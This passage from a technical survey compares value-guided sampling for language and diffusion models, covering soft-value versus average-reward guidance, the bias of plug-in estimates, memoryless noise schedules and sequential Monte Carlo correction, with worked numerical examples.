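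Training can produce such delays. Rohatgi and colleagues tested a task with blocks of five digits, in which the base model chooses the first four at random and the fifth is 1 if those four contain an odd number of 1s. A text passes if every block ends in 0. The outcome of a block is fixed at the fourth digit, but predicting it there requires computing whether a sum is odd or even, which neural networks are known to learn slowly by gradient descent. At the fifth digit, the network only has to read the result. As expected, the networks learned the correct values at the fifth digits well before those at the fourth. A sampler with accurate values only at the fifth digit picks the fourth at random, so it passes a block half the time and all eight blocks with probability 1/256. A sampler that can delete tokens can still use the value at the fifth digit to go back and change the fourth, which a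 sampler that only moves forward cannot do.

A lower temperature β makes the same error in V̂ more damaging, because an error of δ changes a token's weight by a factor of exp(δ/β). For δ = 0.05, the factor is 1.6 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.01. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* compares this weighting with a rule that only checks whether a token's value clears a threshold, so an error matters only if it moves the value across the threshold. In the paper's worst-case calculations, which compare each method with its own error-free version, the threshold rule is more robust when the true values lie far from the threshold, especially with strong guidance. But even without errors, the threshold rule does not generally sample from the target distribution, so its robustness does not mean it is closer to the target.

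### Average reward instead of soft value

The errors discussed so far come from estimating the right quantity inaccurately. Two published methods estimate a different quantity, the average reward U(p) of the base model's completions, and weight tokens by exp(U/β).

The rule is optimal for a token-by-token objective that is defined as if the base model writes everything after the next token. But a sampler that uses the rule doesn't meet this assumption, since guidance steers the later tokens too. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, which uses this objective, acknowledges that it is more restrictive than the usual one for whole answers.

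*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that the same rule is the solution for whole answers under a limit on KL divergence. Its proof correctly splits the gain in reward into contributions from each token, but then optimizes the choice at one position without accounting for how that choice affects what the model can gain later. This step is valid for the last token, but not in general for earlier ones.

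The implied reward shows what the rule optimizes instead. Average rewards are consistent on their own scale, because U(p) is the average of U one token later. The sampler, however, uses their exponentials, and the average of exponentials is never below the exponential of the average. N(p) is therefore at least Ŵ(p) at every prefix, and the sum in r̂ is always a penalty:

r̂(y) = r(y) − β·Σ log( average over the next token of exp([U(next) − U(now)]/β) )

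When the differences are small compared with β, each term is about the variance of U over the next token, divided by 2β. Guidance by average reward is optimal for the true reward minus a penalty at every point where the choice of the next token matters. It avoids openings whose outcome is still undecided, even though the sampler could steer towards the good outcome.

The penalty has no effect if it is the same for every text. In the example with the fraction of 1s, the next digit affects the expected reward equally after every prefix, so average-reward guidance samples exactly from the target. It samples from the wrong distribution when later tokens affect the reward more after some openings than after others.

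### A certain small reward or a rare large one

Zhou and colleagues give an example with two branches. Every text in the left branch has a reward of 0.1. In the right branch, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is 0.05.

Suppose the base model chooses each branch half the time and β = 0.1. Average-reward guidance gives the left branch a weight of exp(1) = 2.72 and the right branch a weight of exp(0.5) = 1.65, so it goes left 62 percent of the time. Soft-value guidance gives the left branch the same weight but the right branch a weight of 0.05·exp(10) + 0.95 = 1,102, so it goes left only 0.25 percent of the time. Once on the right, either sampler finds the reward of 1 more than 99.9 percent of the time, because both use the reward itself for the last choice. The average-reward sampler still favors the left because its value for the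 right branch assumes the base model will make that last choice, and the base model finds the reward only 5 percent of the time.

The implied reward subtracts 0.65 from the reward of every text on the right, so the large reward counts as only 0.35. The average-reward sampler reaches a J of 0.32, compared with 0.63 for the target and 0.075 for the base model. The table shows how temperature affects the two methods.

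| β | Goes left, average reward | Goes left, soft value | Expected reward, average reward | Expected reward, soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 50% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 54% | 37% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 0.25% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 73% | below 0.001% | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 99% | below 0.001% | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Stronger guidance first helps the average-reward sampler and then hurts it. At moderate temperatures, the sampler still often enters the right branch and succeeds there. As β falls towards zero, it always goes left and earns 0.1, while the soft-value sampler always goes right and earns 1. These figures assume that the network predicts the average reward perfectly, so the fall in reward is not due to poor training, though a developer could easily mistake it for that.

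Zhou and colleagues also compare how far the two samplers move from the base model as β approaches zero. They give KL divergences of log(1/p_L) for average-reward guidance and log(1/p_R) for soft-value guidance, where p_L and p_R are the base model's probabilities of going left and right. These figures cover only the first choice. Soft-value guidance also makes an outcome with probability 1/20 nearly certain, which adds log 20, or 3.0. With equal branches, it therefore moves further from the base model (3.7 against 0.7) and gets ten times the reward. If the base model goes left only 1 percent of the time, average-reward guidance moves further (4.6 against 3.0) and still gets less reward.

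### The case for the simpler value

A single sampled completion can change the soft value sharply, while the average reward changes gradually. Suppose a developer estimates the right branch from 20 completions at β = 0.1. If none succeeds, which happens 36 percent of the time, both samplers go left with probability 73 percent. If one succeeds, the average-reward sampler goes left with probability 62 percent and the soft-value sampler with probability 0.25 percent. The soft value is still the better guide here, because averaged over all possible samples, its sampler goes left about 26 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the average-reward sampler.

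The comparison can reverse if the rare high reward is a mistake by the reward model. Suppose every completion of some opening is worthless, but the reward model scores one in 10,000 as 1 and the rest as 0. The average reward is 0.0001, but at β = 0.05 the soft value is 0.54, so guidance by soft value would favor this opening over one with a certain reward of 0.5. That is correct for the stated reward, since the target distribution also favors the error. Guidance by average reward would favor the second opening, which is the better result even though it departs from the target distribution.

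Theory also suggests that soft values become harder to learn at low temperatures. A bound by Zhou and colleagues on the total loss during training depends on the standard deviation of exp(r/β) divided by its mean, a ratio that is large when success is rare. The bound also has a term containing the largest value of exp((maximum reward − soft value)/β). In the two-branch example, this largest value comes from the failed texts on the right, whose soft value is 0, and it is 22,026 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. The bound is an upper limit, so actual training may be much easier.

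For pass-or-fail rewards, the difference in difficulty is smaller because both values depend only on the probability p of success. The average reward is p, and the soft-value weight is 1 + p·(exp(1/β) − 1), so one network that predicts p is enough to compute both. But the soft value requires more accurate estimates when p is small. At β = 0.1, mistaking a p of 0.05 for 0.01 changes the average reward by 0.04 and the soft value by 0.16.

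Han and colleagues defend the average reward by arguing that a fixed base model gives the network a fixed quantity to learn, whereas in standard reinforcement learning the value changes whenever the policy does. The soft value has the same advantage because it is also an average over the base model's completions. Han and colleagues also argue that a pretrained model needs only small changes, which is more specific to the average reward. The soft value is approximately the average reward plus the variance of the reward divided by 2β, so the two nearly agree when rewards vary little compared with β. At β = 1 in the table, the models they guide differ by about one percentage point in how often they go left.

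Tokens that the base model rarely writes cause problems for either kind of value. Han and colleagues first trained a network to score all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary at once. It performed poorly, which they attribute to rare tokens appearing so seldom in training that their scores can be arbitrary. Scoring only the tokens most likely under the base model helped considerably. Performance changed little as the number of scored tokens rose to about 2,000, then declined. Their final method uses a network that takes each candidate token as part of its input text. It scores only the most likely candidates and gives all other tokens the mean of those scores. This prevents rare tokens from benefiting from arbitrarily high estimates, but it also limits how much a very good rare token can gain.

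Average rewards are also easier to reuse. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a developer can train one network for helpfulness and another for brevity, then add their outputs in any proportion. Soft values do not generally add up. An average-reward network also works at any temperature, while a soft value learned at one temperature is wrong at another. Zhou and colleagues solve the temperature problem by training the network to predict the whole distribution of rewards over the base model's completions, which can be used to calculate the soft value at any temperature.

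## Exact calculations of guidance bias in diffusion and flow models

A guided image sampler usually pushes the current state in the direction that increases the value estimate fastest. When the base distribution and the reward are simple enough, the sampler's output distribution has an explicit formula, so the bias from each approximation can be calculated exactly.

### The push and the Doob h-function

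Let time t run from 0, where the state is pure noise, to 1, where it is a finished output. With λ = 1/β, define

h_t(x) = average of exp(λ·r(x₁)) over the outputs x₁ that the base model can still reach from state x at time t

This is the Doob h-function, which plays the same role as the weight W in text generation. The soft value is V = (1/λ)·log h.

Suppose the sampler adds random noise with variance σ_t²·dt during a short time step dt. The next state then has a narrow Gaussian distribution, and exact guidance multiplies that distribution by h. Over such a narrow range log h is almost a straight line, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line only shifts its mean. The shift is σ_t²·∇log h_t(x)·dt, where the gradient ∇ gives the direction and rate of steepest increase. A sampler that adds no noise along the way needs half as much:

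dx/dt = b_t(x) + ½σ_t²·∇log h_t(x)

Here b_t is the base model's velocity. The developer can choose the noise schedule σ_t freely, because stronger denoising can offset extra noise and leave the base model's outputs unchanged. With σ_t² = 2(1 − t)/t, the guided equation produces exactly the target distribution.

Like the soft value, h usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly, and for some rewards no shortcut can fully solve this. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, proved this for a base model that flips d fair coins, each +1 or −1. The reward is −(d + 5)·(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d)², where w₁…w_d are whole numbers and λ = 1. The sum in parentheses is zero exactly when the signs divide the numbers into two groups with equal totals, such as 3 against 2 + 1. An equal split has weight exp(0) = 1. There are fewer than 2^d other sign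 patterns, and each has weight at most exp(−d − 5). So if an equal split exists, the target puts over 99 percent of its probability on equal splits. A fast sampler would therefore solve the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

The proof needs extremely large numbers w, so it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with their size, though Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm is unlikely. They also found efficient algorithms for linear rewards and for positive quadratic rewards that depend on only a few directions. Their follow-up, *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026), extends this to convex rewards that depend on only a few directions. It also shows that concave rewards, including the one in the hardness proof, become tractable if the KL penalty is replaced with a penalty on how far each output moves. This changes the target, because the sampler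 then shifts every output towards higher reward instead of making some outputs more frequent.

### A Gaussian base and a quadratic reward

The usual approximation is the plug-in estimate, which replaces h with the average of exp(λr) over k sampled outputs. Holderrieth and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the true value as k grows. The estimate is biased when k is small, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. At k = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving λ times the reward of a single sampled output.

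In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) first proved that the sampling noise averages out as the steps get smaller, because the program draws fresh samples at every step, but the bias remains. For a smooth reward, the one-sample sampler follows λ times the gradient of the average reward, so it makes the same substitution as average-reward guidance of a language model.

In their main example the base model's outputs are Gaussian and the reward is r(x) = −|x − a|², which peaks at a. In one dimension, let the base distribution have mean μ and variance s². The target is then also Gaussian:

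- its mean lies a fraction 2λs²/(1 + 2λs²) of the way from μ to a
- its variance is s²/(1 + 2λs²)

From state x at time t, the reachable outputs are Gaussian too, with some mean m(x) and variance v_t. Averaging the exponentiated reward over them gives

∇log h_t = −2λ·(m − a)·m′ / (1 + 2λv_t)

where m′ is the rate at which m changes with x. The average reward is −(m − a)² − v_t, and v_t does not depend on x, so the one-sample push is

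λ·∇(average reward) = −2λ·(m − a)·m′

The one-sample push points in the right direction but is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λv_t. For s² = 1 and λ = 1, it is three times as strong as it should be at the start, when v_t = 1, and twice as strong at the halfway point. The factor falls to 1 only at the end, when the output is fully determined.

The final variance can be found by adding up the effect of guidance over the whole process. Let q be the share of the output's variance that the current state already determines, so that v_t = s²(1 − q) and q rises from 0 to 1. While q rises by dq, one-sample guidance lowers the logarithm of the variance, relative to the unguided process, by 2λs²·dq, and exact guidance lowers it by 2λs²·dq/(1 + 2λs²(1 − q)). The totals are 2λs² and log(1 + 2λs²), so the final variance is s²·exp(−2λs²) with one-sample guidance and s²/(1 + 2λs²) with exact guidance. The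 first shrinks exponentially as λ grows, while the second shrinks only in proportion to 1/λ for large λ. A similar calculation shows that one-sample guidance moves the mean by a fraction √(πλs²)·exp(−λs²)·erfi(√(λs²)), where erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to z.

| λ, with s² = 1 | Mean moves, target | Mean moves, one sample | Variance, target | Variance, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
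| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |

At λ = 1, the mean should move two thirds of the way to the peak but goes 8 percent past it. If the peak is two standard deviations from μ, the one-sample sampler gets a higher average reward than the target distribution (−0.16 against −0.78), but its KL divergence from the base model is 2.88 instead of 1.10. Its objective J is therefore 1.16 below the optimum. The unguided model is 3.12 below, so the biased guidance is still better than none. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the excess concentration as reward hacking. The reward in this example is a plain quadratic with no flaws to exploit, so all of the excess comes from the value estimate.

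### Why a smaller λ is not enough

Lowering λ weakens the excessive push but cannot correct both the mean and the variance. Lowering it from 1 to 0.55 corrects the variance to 1/3, but the mean then moves 0.77 of the way instead of 0.67. Lowering it to 0.44 corrects the mean but leaves the variance at 0.41. The same conflict arises for every λ, because the mean goes too far whenever the one-sample variance is right.

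The excess changes over time, so the correction must change too. Dividing by the factor 1 + 2λv_t gives the damping schedule of Dandapanthula and Boffi:

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λv_t), with v_t = s²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²s²)

For s² = 1 and λ = 1, the schedule starts at 1/3, reaches 1/2 at the halfway point and ends at 1. One-sample guidance with this schedule reproduces the exact push at every moment, and therefore the target, without extra computation.

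This damping works in several dimensions only if the base distribution has the same variance in every direction. With variances of 1 and 0.1 in two directions, the push at the start is too strong by factors of 3 and 1.2, and no single λ_t corrects both. Real models have no single s either, so Dandapanthula and Boffi treat it as a setting to tune, where s = 0 means no damping. In their tests, damping recovered the target for a single Gaussian and partly corrected the result for a reward with two peaks. It also reduced reward hacking in images from FLUX.1, a large text-to-image model.

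### How slowly more samples help

Exact guidance depends on the mean of the reachable outputs after reweighting them by exp(λr). The plug-in estimate replaces that mean with a weighted average of k sampled outputs, which can't lie beyond the most extreme sample. On average, the largest of k standard normal draws is at most √(2·log k). Dandapanthula and Boffi use this to prove that the outputs reached with k samples differ from those reached with one by at most a constant times √(log k). Going from 8 samples to 64 raises that bound by only 41 percent.

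This matters most when the peak is far away. With s² = 1, λ = 1 and a peak six standard deviations from μ, the reweighted mean at the start of generation is four standard deviations from μ. Matching it would take at least exp(8), or nearly 3,000, samples per step. For a peak two standard deviations away, the same bound is only three samples. The bound limits how much extra samples can change the result, so in the second case it doesn't rule out a moderate number being useful.

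### Other estimates with the same bias

Several other methods give the same push in this example. One common shortcut scores the network's single-step guess of the finished image. If that guess is accurate, it equals the mean m of the reachable outputs, and the gradient of λ·r(m) is −2λ·(m − a)·m′, which is the one-sample push.

A learned value network can have the same bias even if it predicts its training target perfectly. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) joins the early layers of an image model to the later layers of a reward model, so that the combined model can score noisy images directly. It is trained to predict the average reward instead of the soft value, because this made training more stable. The two nearly agree at small λ, as in the first row of the table, but at λ = 1 and s² = 1, guidance from a perfectly trained network would be three times too strong at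 the start.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, chose the gradient of the average reward deliberately. It involves no logarithm, so a finite number of samples can estimate it without bias. They proved that a sampler that adds noise and follows this push gains exactly twice as much reward as it pays in KL penalty, so it always does at least as well as the base model on the penalized objective. But this guarantee makes no comparison with the target distribution, and in the Gaussian example the same push leads away from it. (For an ordinary linear reward on a Gaussian, the average reward and the soft value have the same gradient, so the plug-in estimate has no bias at all.)

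Takakura and colleagues also examined REINFORCE, an estimator for rewards that have no usable gradient. It weights the gradient of each sampled output's log-probability by exp(λr) and divides by the average weight. They found a large bias even for the linear reward. With one sample, this happens because the weight cancels and the remaining gradient averages to zero, so the reward has no influence.

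Another method, flow map reward guidance, follows the base model's noiseless path from the current state to a single output and uses the reward gradient there. For s² = 1 and λ = 1, Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas give a mean that moves 0.96 of the way and a variance of 0.002. This method's push is on a different scale, so a smaller λ gives a fairer comparison. At λ = 0.175 the variance is correct, but the mean moves only 0.42 of the way. No damping schedule can fix this, because the method overweights one part of the push relative to another.

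### Choosing between separate clusters

A base model's outputs often form separate clusters, such as images with and without a requested object. Exact guidance can favor a distant cluster with a high reward even if the base model rarely reaches it, just as soft-value guidance favored the rare large reward in the two-branch example. A plug-in estimate from a few samples is likely to miss such a cluster.

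Dandapanthula and Boffi proved a complete failure in one case. Half of the base model's outputs form a Gaussian around +μ and half form one around −μ. The reward is 0 for outputs of zero or above and −R for negative outputs. The probabilities of a nonnegative output are:

- target distribution: 1/(1 + exp(−λR))
- plug-in guidance with any number of samples: 1/2
- best-of-n, where the program generates n complete outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward: 1 − 2^(−n)

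The plug-in estimate fails in this example because the program differentiates each sample's reward, and a reward with two flat levels has zero gradient almost everywhere. Even infinitely many samples would not fix this. The true h still has a gradient, because moving the state changes the chance of ending on the correct side. The convergence result of Holderrieth and colleagues doesn't apply because it requires a differentiable reward. With a smooth reward centered near the positive cluster, one-sample guidance did steer more outputs to that side.

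Guided samples also missed the target distribution when the reward was smooth. On a two-dimensional checkerboard with λ = 10, they stayed too spread out because many remained on low-reward squares. Their total variance was 1.93 with one sample per step and 1.40 with eight, compared with 0.46 for the target. The same estimate can therefore concentrate outputs too much within one cluster and leave them too widely spread across clusters.

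Best-of-n does choose between clusters, but the resulting probabilities do not depend on λ. For λR = 1, the target probability is 73 percent, while best-of-2 gives 75 percent and best-of-8 gives 99.6 percent. For λR = 5, the target is 99.3 percent, which lies between best-of-7 and best-of-8. Matching the target requires n = log₂(1 + exp(λR)). A larger n overshoots it, almost eliminating outputs that the target distribution retains. If rewards also vary within a cluster, picking the best of n narrows that cluster too. Methods that reweight many partly finished outputs can instead correct the probabilities during generation.

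### When the starting noise still matters

Even a sampler with the exact h can miss the target. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues identified the reason while studying how to fine-tune image models on a reward. Their KL penalty compares the paths of the tuned and base models from the same starting noise x₀. The best distribution of outputs for a given x₀ is

p*(x₁ | x₀) = p(x₁ | x₀)·exp(λr(x₁)) / h₀(x₀)

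where p is the base model and h₀(x₀) makes the probabilities add up to one. The program draws x₀ before guidance begins, so the distribution of x₀ stays the same. Multiplying by p(x₀) and writing h₀(x₀) as exp(λV(x₀)) gives

p*(x₀, x₁) = p(x₀, x₁)·exp(λr(x₁))·exp(−λV(x₀))

The last factor should not be there. A starting point that leads to good outputs has a high value, so the factor penalizes those outputs. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) named this effect the initial value function bias. The paper's formula has a plus sign because it defines V as a cost.

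For example, suppose there are two equally likely starting noises. The base model produces a good output with probability 0.9 from the first and 0.1 from the second. Let exp(λr) be 9 for good outputs and 1 for bad ones. Half of the base model's outputs are good, so the target probability of a good output is 0.9. Exact guidance raises the probability to 0.988 from the first starting noise and 0.5 from the second, for an average of 0.74. The average falls short of the target because the sampler cannot choose the better starting noise more often.

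If the starting noise completely determines the output, as in a flow model that samples without adding noise, exp(λr(x₁)) and exp(−λV(x₀)) cancel and fine-tuning has no effect. Language models don't have this problem because they start from a fixed prompt, not random noise.

### The memoryless noise schedule

One remedy is to learn a better distribution of starting noise, but that requires a second model. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead add enough noise during generation to make the output independent of x₀. Then V(x₀) is the same for every x₀, the extra factor is constant, and rescaling removes it. For a flow model that mixes noise and data in proportions 1 − t and t, their memoryless schedule is

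σ_t² = 2(1 − t)/t

We can see why it works by running the process backwards from a finished output x₁. With this schedule, the terms that depend on the data distribution cancel out of the backward equation. The remaining terms turn x₁ into a Gaussian with mean t·x₁ and variance (1 − t)² at time t. At t = 0 the mean is 0 and the variance is 1 for any x₁, so the starting noise is independent of the output.

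*Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) proves that multiplying σ_t² by any constant above 0 and up to 1 keeps the process memoryless, so weaker noise can also achieve independence. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call their schedule unique because of a further property: only a model fine-tuned with it can generate from the target with any other schedule, including one without noise. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) explains that training with a different schedule ties the model to that schedule.

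The schedule is infinite at t = 0, so programs have to limit it there. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) adds that such strong early noise may weaken the reward signal during training. In the Gaussian example, the effect of limiting the noise depends on ψ, the squared correlation between x₀ and x₁:

ψ = exp( −∫ σ_t²/S_t dt ), with t running from 0 to 1

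where S_t = (1 − t)² + t²s² is the variance of the unguided state. The memoryless schedule makes the integral infinite and ψ zero. Leaving out the noise for the first 5 percent of the time makes ψ only 0.003 for s² = 1, so a small cutoff does little harm here.

For other schedules, Dandapanthula and Boffi derived the result of guidance with the exact h. The mean moves a fraction

2λs²(1 − ψ) / (1 + 2λs²(1 − ψ))

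of the way to the peak, and the variance is

s²·(1 + 2λs²(1 − ψ)²) / (1 + 2λs²(1 − ψ))²

The mean moves too little and the variance is too large whenever ψ is above zero. With constant noise, σ_t = 1, and s² = λ = 1, ψ is 0.21, the mean moves 0.61 of the way, and the variance is 0.34. These errors are small, but in Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' image experiments, the average score on the training reward was only 0.009 with the same constant noise and 0.882 with the memoryless schedule.

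Dandapanthula and Boffi state these formulas for the noiseless guided sampler, but their derivation applies to the sampler that adds noise. The two samplers agree only when ψ is zero. Solving the noiseless equation directly gives 0.48 and 0.39 for constant noise, a larger error in the same direction. The table uses the noiseless sampler throughout, so the schedule affects only the push. The last column gives the shortfall in J when the peak is two standard deviations from μ.

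| Value estimate | Schedule used in the push | Mean moves | Variance | Shortfall in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Memoryless | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| One sample | Memoryless | 1.08 | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Exact | Constant, σ_t = 1 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One sample | Constant, σ_t = 1 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Either | None | 0 | 1 | 3.12 |

The one-sample estimate pushes too hard and the constant schedule pushes too little, so the two errors partly cancel, but no schedule in this example makes them cancel completely. At ψ = 0.45 the one-sample variance is correct, but the mean moves only half as far as it should. A developer who uses one sample per step and switches from constant noise to the theoretically correct schedule would increase the shortfall from 0.07 to 1.16, unless they also damp the push.

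## Sampling methods that cancel errors in intermediate values

Some samplers are designed to cancel errors in the intermediate values, whereas in the image example two errors happened to offset each other. With enough computation, the distribution of these samplers' finished outputs approaches the target distribution. Poor intermediate estimates slow this convergence but don't change the distribution it approaches. This requires that the program can compute the exact reward of a finished output.

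### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling, the simplest method of this kind, uses no intermediate values. It draws a complete text from the base model, accepts it with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), and otherwise starts again. The accepted texts follow the target distribution exactly.

The drawback is that this method can take many attempts. If the program always accepts a text with the highest possible reward, the average number of attempts equals the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any text. In the earlier example, where a text of *a*, *b* and *c* passes if it contains no *c*, this factor is multiplied by 1.5 for each letter. The program therefore needs about 430,000 attempts on average for 32 letters and 4 × 10¹⁷ for 100. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that only scores finished texts can do much better in general. If the factor may be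 as large as C, some tasks require a number of reward evaluations proportional to C.

Even a yes-or-no check on unfinished texts can greatly reduce the number of model calls. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes D random digits, each 0 or 1, and only the text of all zeros is acceptable. Rejection sampling calls the model D·2ᴰ times on average, which is about 32 billion for D = 30. If a perfect verifier checks after each digit whether the text can still succeed, and the program redraws any digit that fails, the average falls to 2D, or 60.

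But this faster method has the same bias as locally constrained decoding. Suppose a text of three binary digits must contain at least one 0. The method produces 110 with probability 1/4 and each of the six other acceptable texts with probability 1/8, while the target gives each of the seven a probability of 1/7.

### Weights that cancel

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps N unfinished texts at once, called particles. In each round, the program extends every particle by one token drawn from the base model and gives the result the weight

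w_h = Ŵ(p_h) / Ŵ(p_{h−1})

where Ŵ = exp(V̂/β) as before. It then draws N new particles from the extended ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. This step, called resampling, copies some particles and drops others. In the last round, the exact weight exp(r(y)/β) replaces the estimate for the finished text.

Apart from a factor that all particles share, the expected number of copies of a text is its base-model probability times the product of its weights:

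[Ŵ(p₁)/Ŵ(p₀)] · [Ŵ(p₂)/Ŵ(p₁)] ⋯ [exp(r(y)/β)/Ŵ(p_{H−1})] = exp(r(y)/β) / Ŵ(p₀)

Every intermediate estimate appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the estimates cancel and only the true reward and a constant remain. Taking the logarithm of each weight and multiplying by β gives V̂(new) − V̂(old), the bonus in potential-based shaping. In ordinary guidance, the estimates don't cancel because each step divides by N(p), the average estimate one token later, instead of by Ŵ(p).

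The two-token example shows this cancellation. In the first round, the average-reward estimate gives a weight of 3 to *a* and 4 to *b*, when the correct weights are 5 and 4. In the second round, *aa* has weight 9/3, *ab* has 1/3, and *ba* and *bb* each have 4/4. Multiplying each sequence's weights from the two rounds gives 9, 1, 4 and 4, which match the target.

The estimates must be positive wherever success is still possible, because a particle whose weight reaches zero stays at zero. Otherwise the developer can choose them freely. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) suggests hand-made scores that favor partial sentences containing words typical of the desired construction. These scores make the weights less variable without changing the target.

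### Twisted sampling and its counterparts for images

The intermediate estimates are also called twist functions, and the best twist is the true W. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* uses contrastive twist learning to train a network to approximate W. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) describes this method as fitting the twists so that the distribution of prefixes they imply matches that of the target at every length. Training raises the estimate on prefixes from the target and lowers it on prefixes that the current twists favor too much.

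The program need not draw new tokens from the base model. If it draws them from some other distribution, it multiplies the weight by the ratio of the base model's probability to the one it used. When the tokens come from the guided model, the whole weight simplifies to

w = N(p) / Ŵ(p)

where p is the prefix before the new token. The logarithms of these ratios are the terms that separate the implied reward r̂ from the true reward, so the weights restore exactly what guidance distorts. For a consistent estimate they all equal 1, apart from a constant at the prompt, and resampling has nothing to correct.

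*Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Trippe and Naesseth, 2023) does the same for images with the twisted diffusion sampler. The sampler moves each particle by a guided denoising step and weights the particles to correct the error in the guidance. Its results become exact as the number of particles grows, and Wu and colleagues report improvements over uncorrected guidance with as few as two particles.

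*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls its version Feynman–Kac steering. The weights can take any form as long as their product along a complete denoising path is exp(λr). *SteerX* (2025) restates this condition for generating three-dimensional scenes, and *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) carries it over to flow models. Because only the product is constrained, a developer can score the network's biased single-step guess of the finished image and still target the correct distribution. The condition covers the whole path from the starting noise onwards, so it also removes the starting-noise bias of guided diffusion. Copied particles need some randomness in the later steps, or they would produce identical images.

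Setting every intermediate weight to 1 also satisfies the condition. The program then generates N unguided images and reweights them once at the end. *Generative diffusion posterior sampling for informative likelihoods* (2025) calls this method useless for high-dimensional diffusion models. *Conditioning diffusion models by explicit forward-backward bridging* (2024) explains that unguided images are unlikely to resemble the desired ones, so there is little to select from.

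Adding particles cannot fix errors that come from outside the value estimates, such as an inexact starting distribution or inexact denoising steps. *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (2026) treats the particles as an approximation to a process that already contains these errors, so adding more brings the sampler closer to that process, not to the ideal one.

### What a finite number of particles can do

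With one particle, there are no alternatives to select when resampling, so the program reproduces the base model. In the two-token example with average-reward estimates, where the target probability of *aa* is 0.5, the program produces *aa* with probability 0.33 using two particles and about 0.495 using 100.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this bias to a step in every round where the program divides by the total weight of the current particles, which varies by chance. If each run counted in proportion to the product of its average weights, the expected result would be exact for any N. But runs count equally, so those that happen to have a large product have too little influence. One remedy is to accept a run with probability proportional to that product and otherwise restart. If the value estimates are within a constant factor of the truth everywhere,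 the remaining error then shrinks exponentially with the number of particles.

For the ordinary algorithm, Golowich and colleagues bound the total variation distance from the target by

√(C/N) · ( H + Σ √χ²_h ), with h running from 1 to H − 1

Here C is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next token, and χ²_h measures the error of the estimates for prefixes of length h. 1 + χ²_h is the product of the averages of Ŵ/W and W/Ŵ over prefixes from the target. For H = 100, C = 2 and a permitted distance of 0.1, the bound gives 2 million particles if the estimates are perfect and about 6 million if they can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

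Those figures are probably far too pessimistic, but Golowich and colleagues prove that even with perfect estimates, the algorithm can need a number of particles proportional to √H, although token-by-token guidance would be exact with a single text. This is because the algorithm draws tokens from the base model and uses the values only afterwards. In the two-token example, two particles with exact values still produce *aa* only 36 percent of the time. A variant avoids this by extending a randomly chosen particle, keeping the result with a probability proportional to Ŵ(new)/Ŵ(old), and repeating this until it has N new particles. With exact values, the variant needs only one particle.

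A poor estimate causes harm by removing good candidates early. Suppose the estimate after a first *a* is 0.05 instead of 5, and five of ten particles begin with *a*. Each new particle then begins with *a* with probability 0.25/20.25, or 1.2 percent, and in 88 percent of cases no particle beginning with *a* survives the first resampling. Under the target distribution, text begins with *a* 56 percent of the time. The next round would cancel the error by giving any surviving *a* particle 100 times the weight it would get with an accurate estimate, but in most runs none survives. With 1,000 particles, about 12 survive and the correction works.

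Such a loss is hard to detect from the sampler's own output. The product of average weights is an unbiased estimate of Z, the constant that normalizes the target, so estimates that differ widely between runs are a warning. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* derives upper and lower bounds on log Z from this estimate and uses them to measure how far a sampler is from its target. The upper bound requires an exact sample from the target. Without one, the loss can go unnoticed, because runs that all miss the same rare texts will agree with each other.

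Golowich and colleagues tested the predicted effect of errors in a setting where the correct values were known. They had a small language model write 64-token story openings using 32 particles and 50 different estimates of those values, each pulled towards another style of writing, such as a news article. As predicted, the less accurate the estimates were, the further the results fell from the target.

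### Errors that compound in the estimate itself

Zhu and Lu reach a less favorable conclusion using a different measure of error. They limit how inconsistent the estimate can be at each step by assuming that Ŵ(p) is within a factor of 1 + ε of N(p), the average of Ŵ one token later. The number of particles they prove sufficient then grows with (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)). They also prove that any algorithm can need time of order (1 + ε)^(2H/3). For long texts, the amount of computation is manageable only if ε is about 1/H or smaller.
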